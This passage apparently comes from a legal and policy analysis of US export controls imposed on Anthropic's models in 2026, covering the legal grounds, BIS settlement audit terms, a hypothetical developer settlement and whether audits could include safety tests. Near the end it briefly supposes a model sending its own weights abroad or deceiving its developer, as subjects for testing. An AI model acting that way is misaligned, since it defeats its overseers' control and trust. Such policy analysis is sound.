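| Work towards a voluntary security and evaluation standard for the industry | Anthropic's announcement | No checker named |

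The published terms do not mention an auditor, a monitor or a schedule of reports. The closest thing to an outside check came from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's AI testing centre. According to Anthropic, CAISI's researchers tested both the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". CAISI is independent of Anthropic, but it belongs to the department that imposed the controls, and its conclusion is public only through Anthropic's account.

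Some details remain secret, as Spencer Fane points out, so there may be stricter terms that outsiders can't see. For now, the Commerce Secretary seems to decide whether Anthropic is keeping its word. In a 1 September interview, reported in Axios' *Lutnick* (2026), he said, "They've done what we asked." He gave no test that another AI company could use to predict his judgement.

### A licence requirement instead of a settlement

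BIS did not charge Anthropic with a violation, and the company paid no penalty and admitted nothing. No one had told it that the models it released needed a licence. Its reason to negotiate was that it could not sell them to foreigners, or in practice to anyone, until Lutnick changed his mind.

That gave the government faster results than a settlement. Cadence agreed to plead guilty more than four years after its first subpoena, whereas Anthropic made its commitments within 18 days. The threat is also easier to repeat. BIS could activate ZTE's suspended export ban only by showing that ZTE had broken its terms. Lutnick reserved the right to restore Anthropic's licence requirement "should circumstances change or should Anthropic fail to adhere to its commitments". Circumstances could change without Anthropic doing anything wrong, and according to Spencer Fane the letter guarantees no notice,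 hearing or appeal.

The commitments are much vaguer than settlement terms. Cadence's settlement specifies which twelve months each audit must cover, when the report is due and which BIS office will receive it. A promise to work with the government on "protocols and standards" could mean an occasional meeting or something close to official approval of every release.

Anthropic's undertakings, though, are closer in subject to AI safety than any audit in the BIS settlements. Seagate's auditors check whether shipments needed licences, while government evaluators with early access to a Claude model can test its capabilities and whether its safeguards work. BIS obtained the undertakings by controlling the product directly, without first having to find that Anthropic had broken a rule.

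### How a breach could lead to an audit

Disobeying the June letter could have led to an ordinary enforcement case. If Anthropic had restored Fable 5 for all customers on 20 June without a licence, and the letter was legally valid, giving a foreign customer access would have been an unlicensed export. BIS would not have needed to prove knowledge for its basic civil charge, but could easily have proved it because the Secretary had written to the chief executive. The letter would also have helped prosecutors show that the company acted wilfully.

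The penalties could have been large even though many subscriptions are cheap. If BIS had counted 1,000 foreign subscribers as 1,000 violations, the fixed sum per violation would have allowed a penalty of up to about $374 million. BIS might instead have counted each account once per day, or each request. It has no known precedent for counting violations involving a hosted model.

A company facing such a sum would have good reason to settle, and BIS could then require audits of who had used the model and under what authority. If prosecutors also obtained a guilty plea, they could add compliance reports or a monitor. Judging by BIS's recent cases, the audits would probably be internal unless officials insisted on an outside auditor.

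An accidental breach seems more likely than open defiance. Between 26 and 30 June, approved organisations could share Mythos 5 with their foreign employees, but a foreign contractor working beside them might not have been covered. If Anthropic had given that contractor an account, BIS could have brought a civil charge even if nobody meant to break the rules.

Anthropic may find it easier to comply selectively next time. HSF Kramer's *License to Model* (2026) reports that the company changed its privacy policy to say it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. With that data it could perhaps keep a model running for Americans. But it would have to classify a huge number of accounts correctly, and each mistake could be a violation. Switching the model off for everyone is expensive but carries little risk of such mistakes.

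Since 30 June, failing to keep a commitment would not by itself be an export violation, and the obvious consequence would be a new licence requirement. But making a false statement to BIS can be a violation. If Anthropic lied to BIS about malicious use of a model, the government might have grounds for a case, and for audit terms in a settlement.

### Whether using a model is an export

Lutnick relied on two legal grounds, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The first is a provision of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. An export control expert told Reuters that Commerce had never used it before. The second is a BIS rule that lets the agency require a licence if there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in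 certain countries.

*Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* (Loveless, 2026) sets out the case for the controls. Export law has always covered intangible technology and software, and it exists to regulate technology with both civilian and military uses, such as an advanced AI model. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave officials a factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. A practical argument for a worldwide rule is that a Chinese intelligence officer could open an account in Canada.

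Customers never received the model, which weakens the government's position. BIS usually treats technology as "released" when someone sees or obtains the technology itself, such as source code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* cites a 2016 rule in which BIS explained that "merely seeing an item briefly" is not necessarily a release, and that potential access is not a release either. A Fable 5 user sees neither the weights nor the code. BIS's 2009 opinion on cloud computing and its similar opinions in 2011 and 2014 also count against the government.

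The government could reply that enough answers reveal the model. In "distillation", a rival sends a model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the replies. Anthropic itself has accused Chinese developers of doing this. The *Harvard Law Review* essay compares this to ordinary software. The EAR do not treat giving a foreigner in the United States a program's object code, the version that a computer runs, as a deemed export, even though an engineer can sometimes work out the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation probably doesn't make every chat with a model a deemed export.

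Rozenshtein thinks export law could arguably cover some of the models' answers. The EAR define technology as information needed to develop, produce or use certain items, so instructions for a controlled cyber weapon might qualify. This argument supports blocking such answers better than it supports banning foreigners from using the model to write a contract or plan a holiday. Justifying a ban on all access would also require the claim that Anthropic's safeguards could not block the controlled answers while allowing ordinary uses, which is the factual point the two sides disputed. The letter also restricted the models themselves and did not identify any controlled item that their answers would help to make.

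The directive's worldwide reach is especially a problem for the second legal ground. BIS normally uses "is informed" letters to restrict dealings with particular customers or destinations, and the military-intelligence rule names specific countries. Mayer Brown says a requirement covering every foreign person, regardless of country or purpose, is unprecedented.

Critics also cite the Remote Access Security Act, arguing that Congress would hardly need the bill if BIS already had power over remote access. That argument is suggestive but not conclusive, because legislators sometimes pass a law to settle a doubt. BIS's consistent position over many years is stronger evidence.

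The procedure is also disputed. The four House members asked whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public notice process that they say the statute requires for emerging technologies. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one, according to S&P Global (2026).

On the evidence so far, the critics have the better argument about ordinary customers. The government has a much stronger case when it comes to employees who can copy or inspect the weights. But a ban limited to those employees would not have stopped anyone from using the reported jailbreak, and it could have shut out some of the researchers needed to fix it.

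No court ruled on any of this during the shutdown. Anthropic chose not to sue. It had already filed confidentially to go public, and a long lawsuit with its best models offline would have been costly. Legion LegalTech, a customer, sued on 23 June. It had built its platform on Fable 5 and argued that the directive exceeded the government's powers under the export control and emergency economic powers statutes, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026). Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later, which may allow a judge to dismiss the case without ruling on those powers.

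### Free speech

In the 1990s the digital rights group EFF challenged export restrictions on encryption programs and helped establish that the First Amendment protects code as speech. It now argues that controls on AI models threaten free expression, because people need these tools to communicate and create.

That precedent fits published weights best. A developer who posts weights online is distributing code to the public, much as the encryption programmers wanted to. If the government required a licence first, it would be restraining publication in advance, which American courts are especially reluctant to allow. The January 2025 rule avoided that dispute by exempting published weights.

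The First Amendment argument is less direct for a hosted model, because the provider publishes no code. Courts have not settled how far the amendment protects a model's answers or a customer's access to them. The government would also argue that it was restricting a hacking tool, regardless of any opinions in the model's output. American customers who lost access would probably have stronger claims than foreigners abroad, but the letter did not require Anthropic to cut Americans off.

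Legion's lawsuit makes a related argument from the emergency economic powers statute, which protects "informational materials" from sanctions. Lutnick relied on the export control statute, which has no identical limit. The EAR do exclude published software, and the *Harvard Law Review* essay suggests that Anthropic might have used that exclusion because so many people had access to Fable 5. That suggestion is in tension with the critics' main argument, because if customers never received the model, it is hard to say that Anthropic had published it.

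### Export powers as a licensing system

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had signed an executive order inviting AI developers to give the government up to 30 days to examine their most advanced models before release. The order stated that it did not authorise any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* describes the directive as the preclearance system that the order had disclaimed, with even less process.

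The two are technically compatible, because the order said only that it created no licensing power and did not remove powers that Commerce already claimed under export law. But a developer deciding whether to volunteer for testing now has to consider what happened to Anthropic.

On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI limited its new model GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared a broad launch. No public evidence shows that OpenAI received its own export control letter. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that no letter was needed, because the action against Anthropic served as an implicit threat to every developer.

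People other than the administration's opponents also argue that this is licensing. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) presents the argument of a commentator who predicted, when Trump signed the order, that it would become an involuntary approval system. The commentator saw the treatment of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 as confirmation.

The two cases may, however, show an emergency response rather than a lasting system, since they occurred in the same month and both involved new hacking abilities. OpenAI called its limited release a short-term step. The Center for American Progress concedes that the action against Anthropic may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done something similar. Its main concern is that officials could favour friendly companies or users without having to explain themselves. That concern is harder to dismiss because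 the administration reportedly completed the framework for voluntary testing in early August but did not publish it.

Under an ordinary licensing system, developers would at least know which models need approval, what standard they must meet and how to appeal. BIS could move towards such a system without a new statute, at least for weights. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could put models with specified technical features into a temporary category on its control list that it uses for newly controlled items. Developers would then know before a release whether they needed a licence. If BIS applied such a control to hosted use as well, it would still need a court or Congress to agree that using a model is an export.

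## What an export-control audit of an AI developer would examine

BIS writes new audit terms for each settlement, so what an auditor could examine at an AI developer would depend largely on which earlier case BIS followed. The five main cases differ widely:

| Company | Who audits | Who chooses and pays the auditor | Scope | Who receives the results | Sanction for a missed audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
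| ZTE (2018 terms) | The court's monitor, then BIS's coordinator | A judge chose the monitor and BIS the coordinator, whom ZTE pays | All export compliance | BIS and ZTE's leadership | Ten-year export ban; up to $400 million |
| Seagate | An outside consultant once; its own staff may do the other two | Seagate | Foreign direct product rules only | BIS | Five-year export ban; loss of licences |
| Cadence | Its own staff may do both | Cadence | Everything subject to the EAR | BIS (prosecutors get separate reports) | Loss of licences |
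| Applied Materials | Its own staff may do both | Applied | Chipmaking equipment sent to China or moved within it | BIS | Three-year export ban; loss of licences |
| SAP | Its own staff could do all three | SAP | Compliance with the EAR generally | BIS and prosecutors | Loss of licences |

None of these terms requires anyone to publish the results.

For an AI developer, the audit's scope could matter even more than the choice of auditor. Cadence's clause covers every export, including deemed exports, so an auditor would have to ask which engineers in San Francisco can copy a model's weights. An auditor would have no reason to ask this under a clause like Applied's, which covers one type of product and one country.

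Losing export licences is a serious threat to a company that ships controlled equipment every week, but it might mean little to an AI developer that runs its models in American data centres and rarely needs a licence. BIS would probably need a suspended export ban or a suspended fine to put the same pressure on the developer.

### BIS's sample audit module

The orders for Seagate, Cadence and Applied all require audits "in substantial compliance" with a sample audit module, a ten-page checklist at the back of the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Export Compliance Guidelines* (January 2017). The bureau still recommends the module on its website. For each item, the company marks whether a procedure is in operation, needs adding, needs revising or does not apply.

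| Subject | What the module asks |
|---|---|
| Screening | Does the company check each customer's name, address and associated people against government lists? Can it put an order on hold if there is a match? |
| Licences | Has it classified its products correctly? Does it follow up on licence conditions? Does it have licences for foreign staff who need them, and a plan for protecting controlled technology? |
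| Training | Does the training fit each person's job? Does it cover deemed exports and warning signs? Does the company log attendance? |
| Records | Does it keep records for at least five years, including licences, invoices and a log of visitors? |
| Violations | Can staff report concerns anonymously? Does the company have criteria for opening an investigation, and procedures for disciplining staff and notifying the government? |

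The remaining questions cover senior managers' support, the company's own audit programme and its compliance manual.

A company with good paperwork could meet most of these criteria. The module says that an audit "may" include interviews with key export staff and a sample of completed customer checks, but it requires neither and sets no sample size. The Cadence and Applied orders partly make up for this by also requiring an assessment of whether the company complied with the EAR. This is more demanding because the auditor must examine what the company did as well as its procedures.

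Still, the guidelines' advice is sound. They recommend looking up a customer's address on an online map and checking that its email addresses contain the company's name. They also list it as a warning sign if a customer's financial information is unavailable from normal commercial sources. In the Cadence case, CSCC, the front for a military university, would have failed all three checks.

The module predates most of the problems an AI developer would face. It has no questions about model weights, hosted models or rented computing power. It also has no explicit question about who owns a customer, although the November 2026 rules often depend on the ultimate parent company. The compliance requirements that the Department of Justice negotiated with Cadence in 2025 are more up to date. For example, they include rules for preserving work messages sent on apps that delete them automatically.

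The module warns that it cannot include every requirement, so an auditor at an AI developer would have to write new questions. An internal auditor who wanted an easy result could leave them out.

### A hypothetical settlement

In a hypothetical case, BIS sends an AI developer an "is informed" letter. The letter requires a licence to give foreign nationals the weights of the developer's best model, and a licence to supply services based on that model to a Chinese affiliate of a company on the Entity List. In spring 2027, a manager lets a foreign employee copy the weights and the sales team sells the affiliate $40 million worth of these services, both without a licence.

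The example depends on the letter because BIS no longer has a general licence requirement for weights, and its suspended rule on affiliates may not be back in force by then. The example also assumes that the letter is lawful, though critics dispute that using a hosted model is an export.

If the developer made 40 sales of $1 million each, the maximum civil penalty on the sales would be twice their value:

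40 × 2 × $1 million = $80 million

The maximum stays at $80 million however the developer divides the sales, unless individual sales are so small that the fixed sum of $374,474 per violation is higher. If the developer sent 1,000 invoices for $40,000 each and BIS treated each as a violation, the maximum would be about $374 million. For services billed by use, how BIS counts violations could therefore affect the maximum penalty more than the price does.

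The copied weights would add at least $374,474 to the maximum, and perhaps far more if BIS estimated their market value.

The actual penalty would probably be lower, as in most BIS settlements. At the rate Seagate paid, the developer would pay about $11 million on the $40 million in sales. At Bosch's rate it would pay $20 million, and at Applied's the full $80 million.

Now suppose that the developer settles in late July 2029, exactly four years after Cadence, and that BIS copies Cadence's audit clause:

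| Event | Date |
|---|---|
| Violations | Spring 2027 |
| Settlement | Late July 2029 |
| First audit year | 1 September 2029 to 31 August 2030 |
| First report due | 1 March 2031 |
| Second audit year | 1 September 2030 to 31 August 2031 |
| Second report due | 1 March 2032 |

These audits would not cover anything before September 2029, including the copying in 2027. If other employees had also copied the weights in 2028, the auditor would have no duty to find out. Seagate's external audit mostly covered the years before its settlement. A similar audit would make more sense here because a stolen or misplaced copy of the weights stays usable for years.

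If prosecutors also obtained a guilty plea on Cadence's terms, the developer could not escape its duties by selling the business. Cadence must give prosecutors 30 days' notice before selling operations material to the company, and the buyer must agree to take on the plea agreement's obligations.

### What the auditor would sample

To assess compliance at this developer, a competent auditor would want at least these records:

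| Records | What the auditor would look for |
|---|---|
| Logs of who opened or copied the weights | Foreign employees or contractors without a licence |
| Personnel and immigration records | Errors in the nationality or residence status that the access system relies on |
| Licence decisions for each model | New versions that nobody checked against BIS's letter |
| New and renewed customer accounts | Owners, addresses and the results of screening |
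| Orders that staff released after an automatic block | Who released them, and on what legal reasoning |
| Usage and payment records for large accounts | Users or payers other than the named customer |
| Support tickets, expense claims and event invitations | Other names for the customer |
| Internal complaints about exports | Whether anyone investigated them and told BIS |

Released blocks deserve particular attention because staff at both Applied and Bosch repeatedly overrode their companies' systems on the basis of a legal mistake.

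The row on support tickets and expense claims comes from the Cadence case, where an auditor who read only the export paperwork would have missed the following evidence. BIS found that a salesperson's expense report from a 2017 trip named the customer as Central South CAD Center (CSCC) but also, twice, as the university. When CSCC's staff wanted to attend training abroad, Cadence's Chinese subsidiary wrote invitation letters that named the university as their employer. One technician described the site of Cadence's equipment as a "military based campus".

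The auditor would also have to decide which accounts to examine. Suppose the developer has 10,000 business customers, and staff skipped the ownership check for 1% of them. A random sample of 300 accounts would have about a 95% chance of including at least one of those failures. But the same sample would have only a 3% chance of including a single disguised affiliate. Random samples are good for finding widespread carelessness, but to find a customer that someone is hiding, the auditor would also need to pick out suspicious accounts, such as large customers with little public record.

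### Which safety commitments the audit would test

AI developers have made various public commitments about safety, some of which overlap with export compliance. An audit on Cadence's terms would relate to them as follows:

| Safety commitment | Would the audit test it? |
|---|---|
| Protect model weights from theft | Yes, if an export control covers the weights |
| Limit which staff can reach the weights | Yes, for foreign staff |
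| Check who customers are | Yes |
| Monitor use of the model for misuse | Perhaps, if the misuse involves a foreign customer or a weapons programme |
| Test models for dangerous capabilities | No, unless the licence requirement depends on those capabilities |
| Test models for misaligned behaviour, such as deceiving the people who oversee them | No |

The audit and the commitment have different aims, even where they overlap. A good security team worries about anyone who could steal the weights, including an American engineer who needs money. The deemed export rules concern only foreign nationals, so that engineer would pass the check. The audit module covers whether the company has safeguards for controlled technology, but it doesn't require anyone to try breaking through them. Hiring experts to attempt a break-in would test weight security much better.

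Customer checks match the needs of AI oversight more closely. A developer needs to know who its customers are both to comply with export law and to keep its models away from dangerous users, and the same records would show whether it knows them.

An export auditor reviewing misuse monitoring would mainly check whether the staff who watch for misuse tell the export team what they see. For example, they should report a foreign customer who keeps asking about missile guidance, because export rules can require a licence when a company knows that its product will support certain weapons programmes. Cadence's finance staff failed to pass their doubts about CSCC to the export team. However, an export auditor would have no interest in an American who used the model to defraud other Americans.

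A normal export audit does not include tests for dangerous capabilities, because the auditor checks who received a product and whether the transfer required a licence. A developer could comply fully with export law while selling Americans a model that helps them make a biological weapon.

BIS could bring capability tests into an export-control audit by basing its controls on what a model can do. The January 2025 rule based its licence requirement for model weights on the computing power used in training, which a developer can calculate without testing the model. If a new rule instead covered models that could carry out certain cyberattacks, a developer would have to test for that ability to know whether it needed a licence. The audit module already covers whether a company has classified its products correctly, so the auditor would then have a reason to examine the tests. However, a developer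 would have an incentive to run weak tests, since a poor score would free it from the licence requirement.

### Whether a settlement could cover safety tests

BIS might instead try to write tests for dangerous capabilities and misaligned behaviour into a settlement. Its guidance allows "other compliance measures" as well as audits, and a company under pressure might accept terms that go well beyond checking exports, as ZTE did when it agreed to replace two boards of directors.

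However, "compliance" in this guidance most naturally means compliance with the EAR, and a company's agreement does not give an agency new powers. Even Cadence's plea agreement, which is broader than its settlement with BIS, limits the required compliance programme to export control and sanctions law.

In *Local No. 93 v. City of Cleveland* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a judge may approve a consent decree that gives more relief than the judge could have ordered after a trial. But the decree must resolve a dispute within the court's jurisdiction, stay within the general scope of the case and further the purposes of the law on which the case is based. A judge reviewing a BIS settlement might well reason in the same way, although the decision does not directly govern BIS settlements because they are not court decrees.

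By that standard, some tests would be much easier to justify than others:

- **Whether the model gives foreign users controlled weapons information.** This is closely related to export law, and BIS could probably include it.
- **Whether the model could send its own weights or other controlled files abroad without permission.** This is a test for one kind of misaligned behaviour, but BIS could present it as a check on safeguards against unlicensed exports.
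- **Whether the model deceives its developer or American customers.** This has little to do with exports, and BIS would have trouble explaining why it belongs in the settlement.

An unlawful term might still stand because no one challenges it. Companies that settle usually give up their right to go to court, and outsiders would struggle to show that the term had harmed them. But if BIS tried to enforce the term, for example by banning a developer's exports because its model had failed a deception test, the developer would have strong reason to argue that BIS had exceeded its powers.

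Another problem is that audit reports go to BIS field offices, whose staff investigate export violations and may not be able to judge whether a test of a model's behaviour was any good. A settlement could send the test results to CAISI, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, which would solve the lack of expertise but not the legal doubt.

### Audits come late

An audit under a settlement comes only after a violation, and often years after it. The delays in the recent cases are easy to measure:

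| Company | First charged transaction | First audit report due | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seagate | August 2020 | May 2024 | 3 years 9 months |
| Applied Materials | March 2021 | July 2027 | 6 years 4 months |
| Cadence | September 2015 | March 2027 | 11 years 6 months |

Even a four-year delay would be a serious problem at an AI developer, because the company would probably have replaced the model in question several times before the first report arrived.

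The audit is meant to improve the company's practices, which last longer than any one model. A company that expects an investigation can also improve its practices long before the settlement. Cadence began strengthening its compliance programme in 2020, five years before it pleaded guilty. Other companies may also learn from the published order, although Bosch kept selling to Huawei after a supplier told it about Seagate's penalty.

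BIS could also require the first audit report sooner after a settlement. SAP's first audit covered the year before its settlement, and the report was due six months after the settlement. On the same timetable, the report in the hypothetical case would have arrived in January 2030 instead of March 2031. But the audit clause cannot shorten the investigation that precedes a settlement, so a settlement is a poor way to deal with an urgent danger from a new model.

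### The results are confidential

Under the Export Control Reform Act, BIS must withhold information it collects through licensing, reporting requirements and enforcement, unless the Commerce Secretary decides that releasing it is in the national interest. This rule almost certainly covers audit reports sent to BIS under a settlement, so the public would not learn whether a developer had kept its promises about weight security.

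There are good reasons for some secrecy. A full report would describe how the developer protects its weights and where the protection is weak, which would help a thief. Staff may also speak more openly to an auditor if they don't expect their words to be published.

These reasons do not justify keeping everything secret. BIS could ask a developer to agree in the settlement to publish a short statement giving the auditor's name, the period covered, the number of possible violations and whether the company had fixed them. None of that would help a thief much. At present, outsiders cannot confirm that an audit took place, as with Seagate.

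Congress has better access than the public because the Act lets the relevant committees request this information, though they generally may not disclose confidential material. A committee could compare several companies' audits and ask BIS why it had accepted a weak one. This would provide some oversight of BIS as well as of the companies, but only if members of Congress took an interest.

### The auditor may depend on the company

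An internal auditor works for the company under review, and an outside auditor the company selects may want to be hired again. BIS's guidelines address this conflict of interest without resolving it. They recommend giving the audit team "complete autonomy" but also advise it to share its findings with the audited departments before finishing the report, partly to "ensure buy in". This can correct factual errors, but it also lets those departments argue for softer wording.

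Under the module, companies should address conflicts of interest between auditors and the divisions they audit, but each company decides how. The guidelines also describe periodic external audits as good business practice "if resources allow", because an outsider can give an unbiased view. Cadence and Applied could easily have afforded an external audit, but BIS didn't require one from either company.

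Insiders have the advantage of knowing the company's systems. SAP's own auditors identified its main weakness in 2006, years before any investigation. Internal reporting channels also matter between audits. Arnold & Porter's *BIS Announces $252.5 Million Settlement With Applied Materials* (2026) lists maintaining ways for staff to report export concerns among Applied's obligations. At an AI developer, an engineer may notice a colleague copying model weights long before any auditor does.

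But these are arguments for using internal auditors as well as outsiders. BIS could reserve the right to reject an AI developer's choice of auditor and bar the developer from employing the auditor afterwards, as it did with ZTE in 2017. However, few people outside the leading developers may know enough about their systems to audit them well.

### Officials could use audits selectively

The most worrying objection is that officials could use an audit to punish a developer they dislike or spare one they favour. The guidance does not specify when BIS should require an outside auditor, so two developers that broke the same rule could receive very different terms. The ZTE case showed that a president may intervene in enforcement for reasons unrelated to compliance, and the June 2026 directive applied only to Anthropic.

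A settlement gives a company somewhat more protection than a directive like the one to Anthropic, which cited no violation. BIS has to set out specific violations, and it publishes the charges and the order, so outsiders can compare how it treats different companies. But a company that settles usually gives up its chance to have a judge test the charges. A weak case could still lead to an audit if the developer was about to raise money or release a model and could not wait out a long dispute.

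The wording of the terms also affects how easily officials can abuse them. The Bureau of Industry and Security can activate Seagate's suspended export ban if a payment or audit is late, and anyone with the records can check whether it was. Under Cadence's plea agreement, by contrast, prosecutors have "sole and exclusive discretion" to decide whether the company has broken its promises.

That difference matters for any attempt to add safety tests to a settlement. It is easy to establish whether a developer delivered a report by 1 March, but experts acting in good faith could disagree about whether it tested a new model thoroughly enough. If an export ban depended on such a judgement, officials would have far more room to favour one developer over another.
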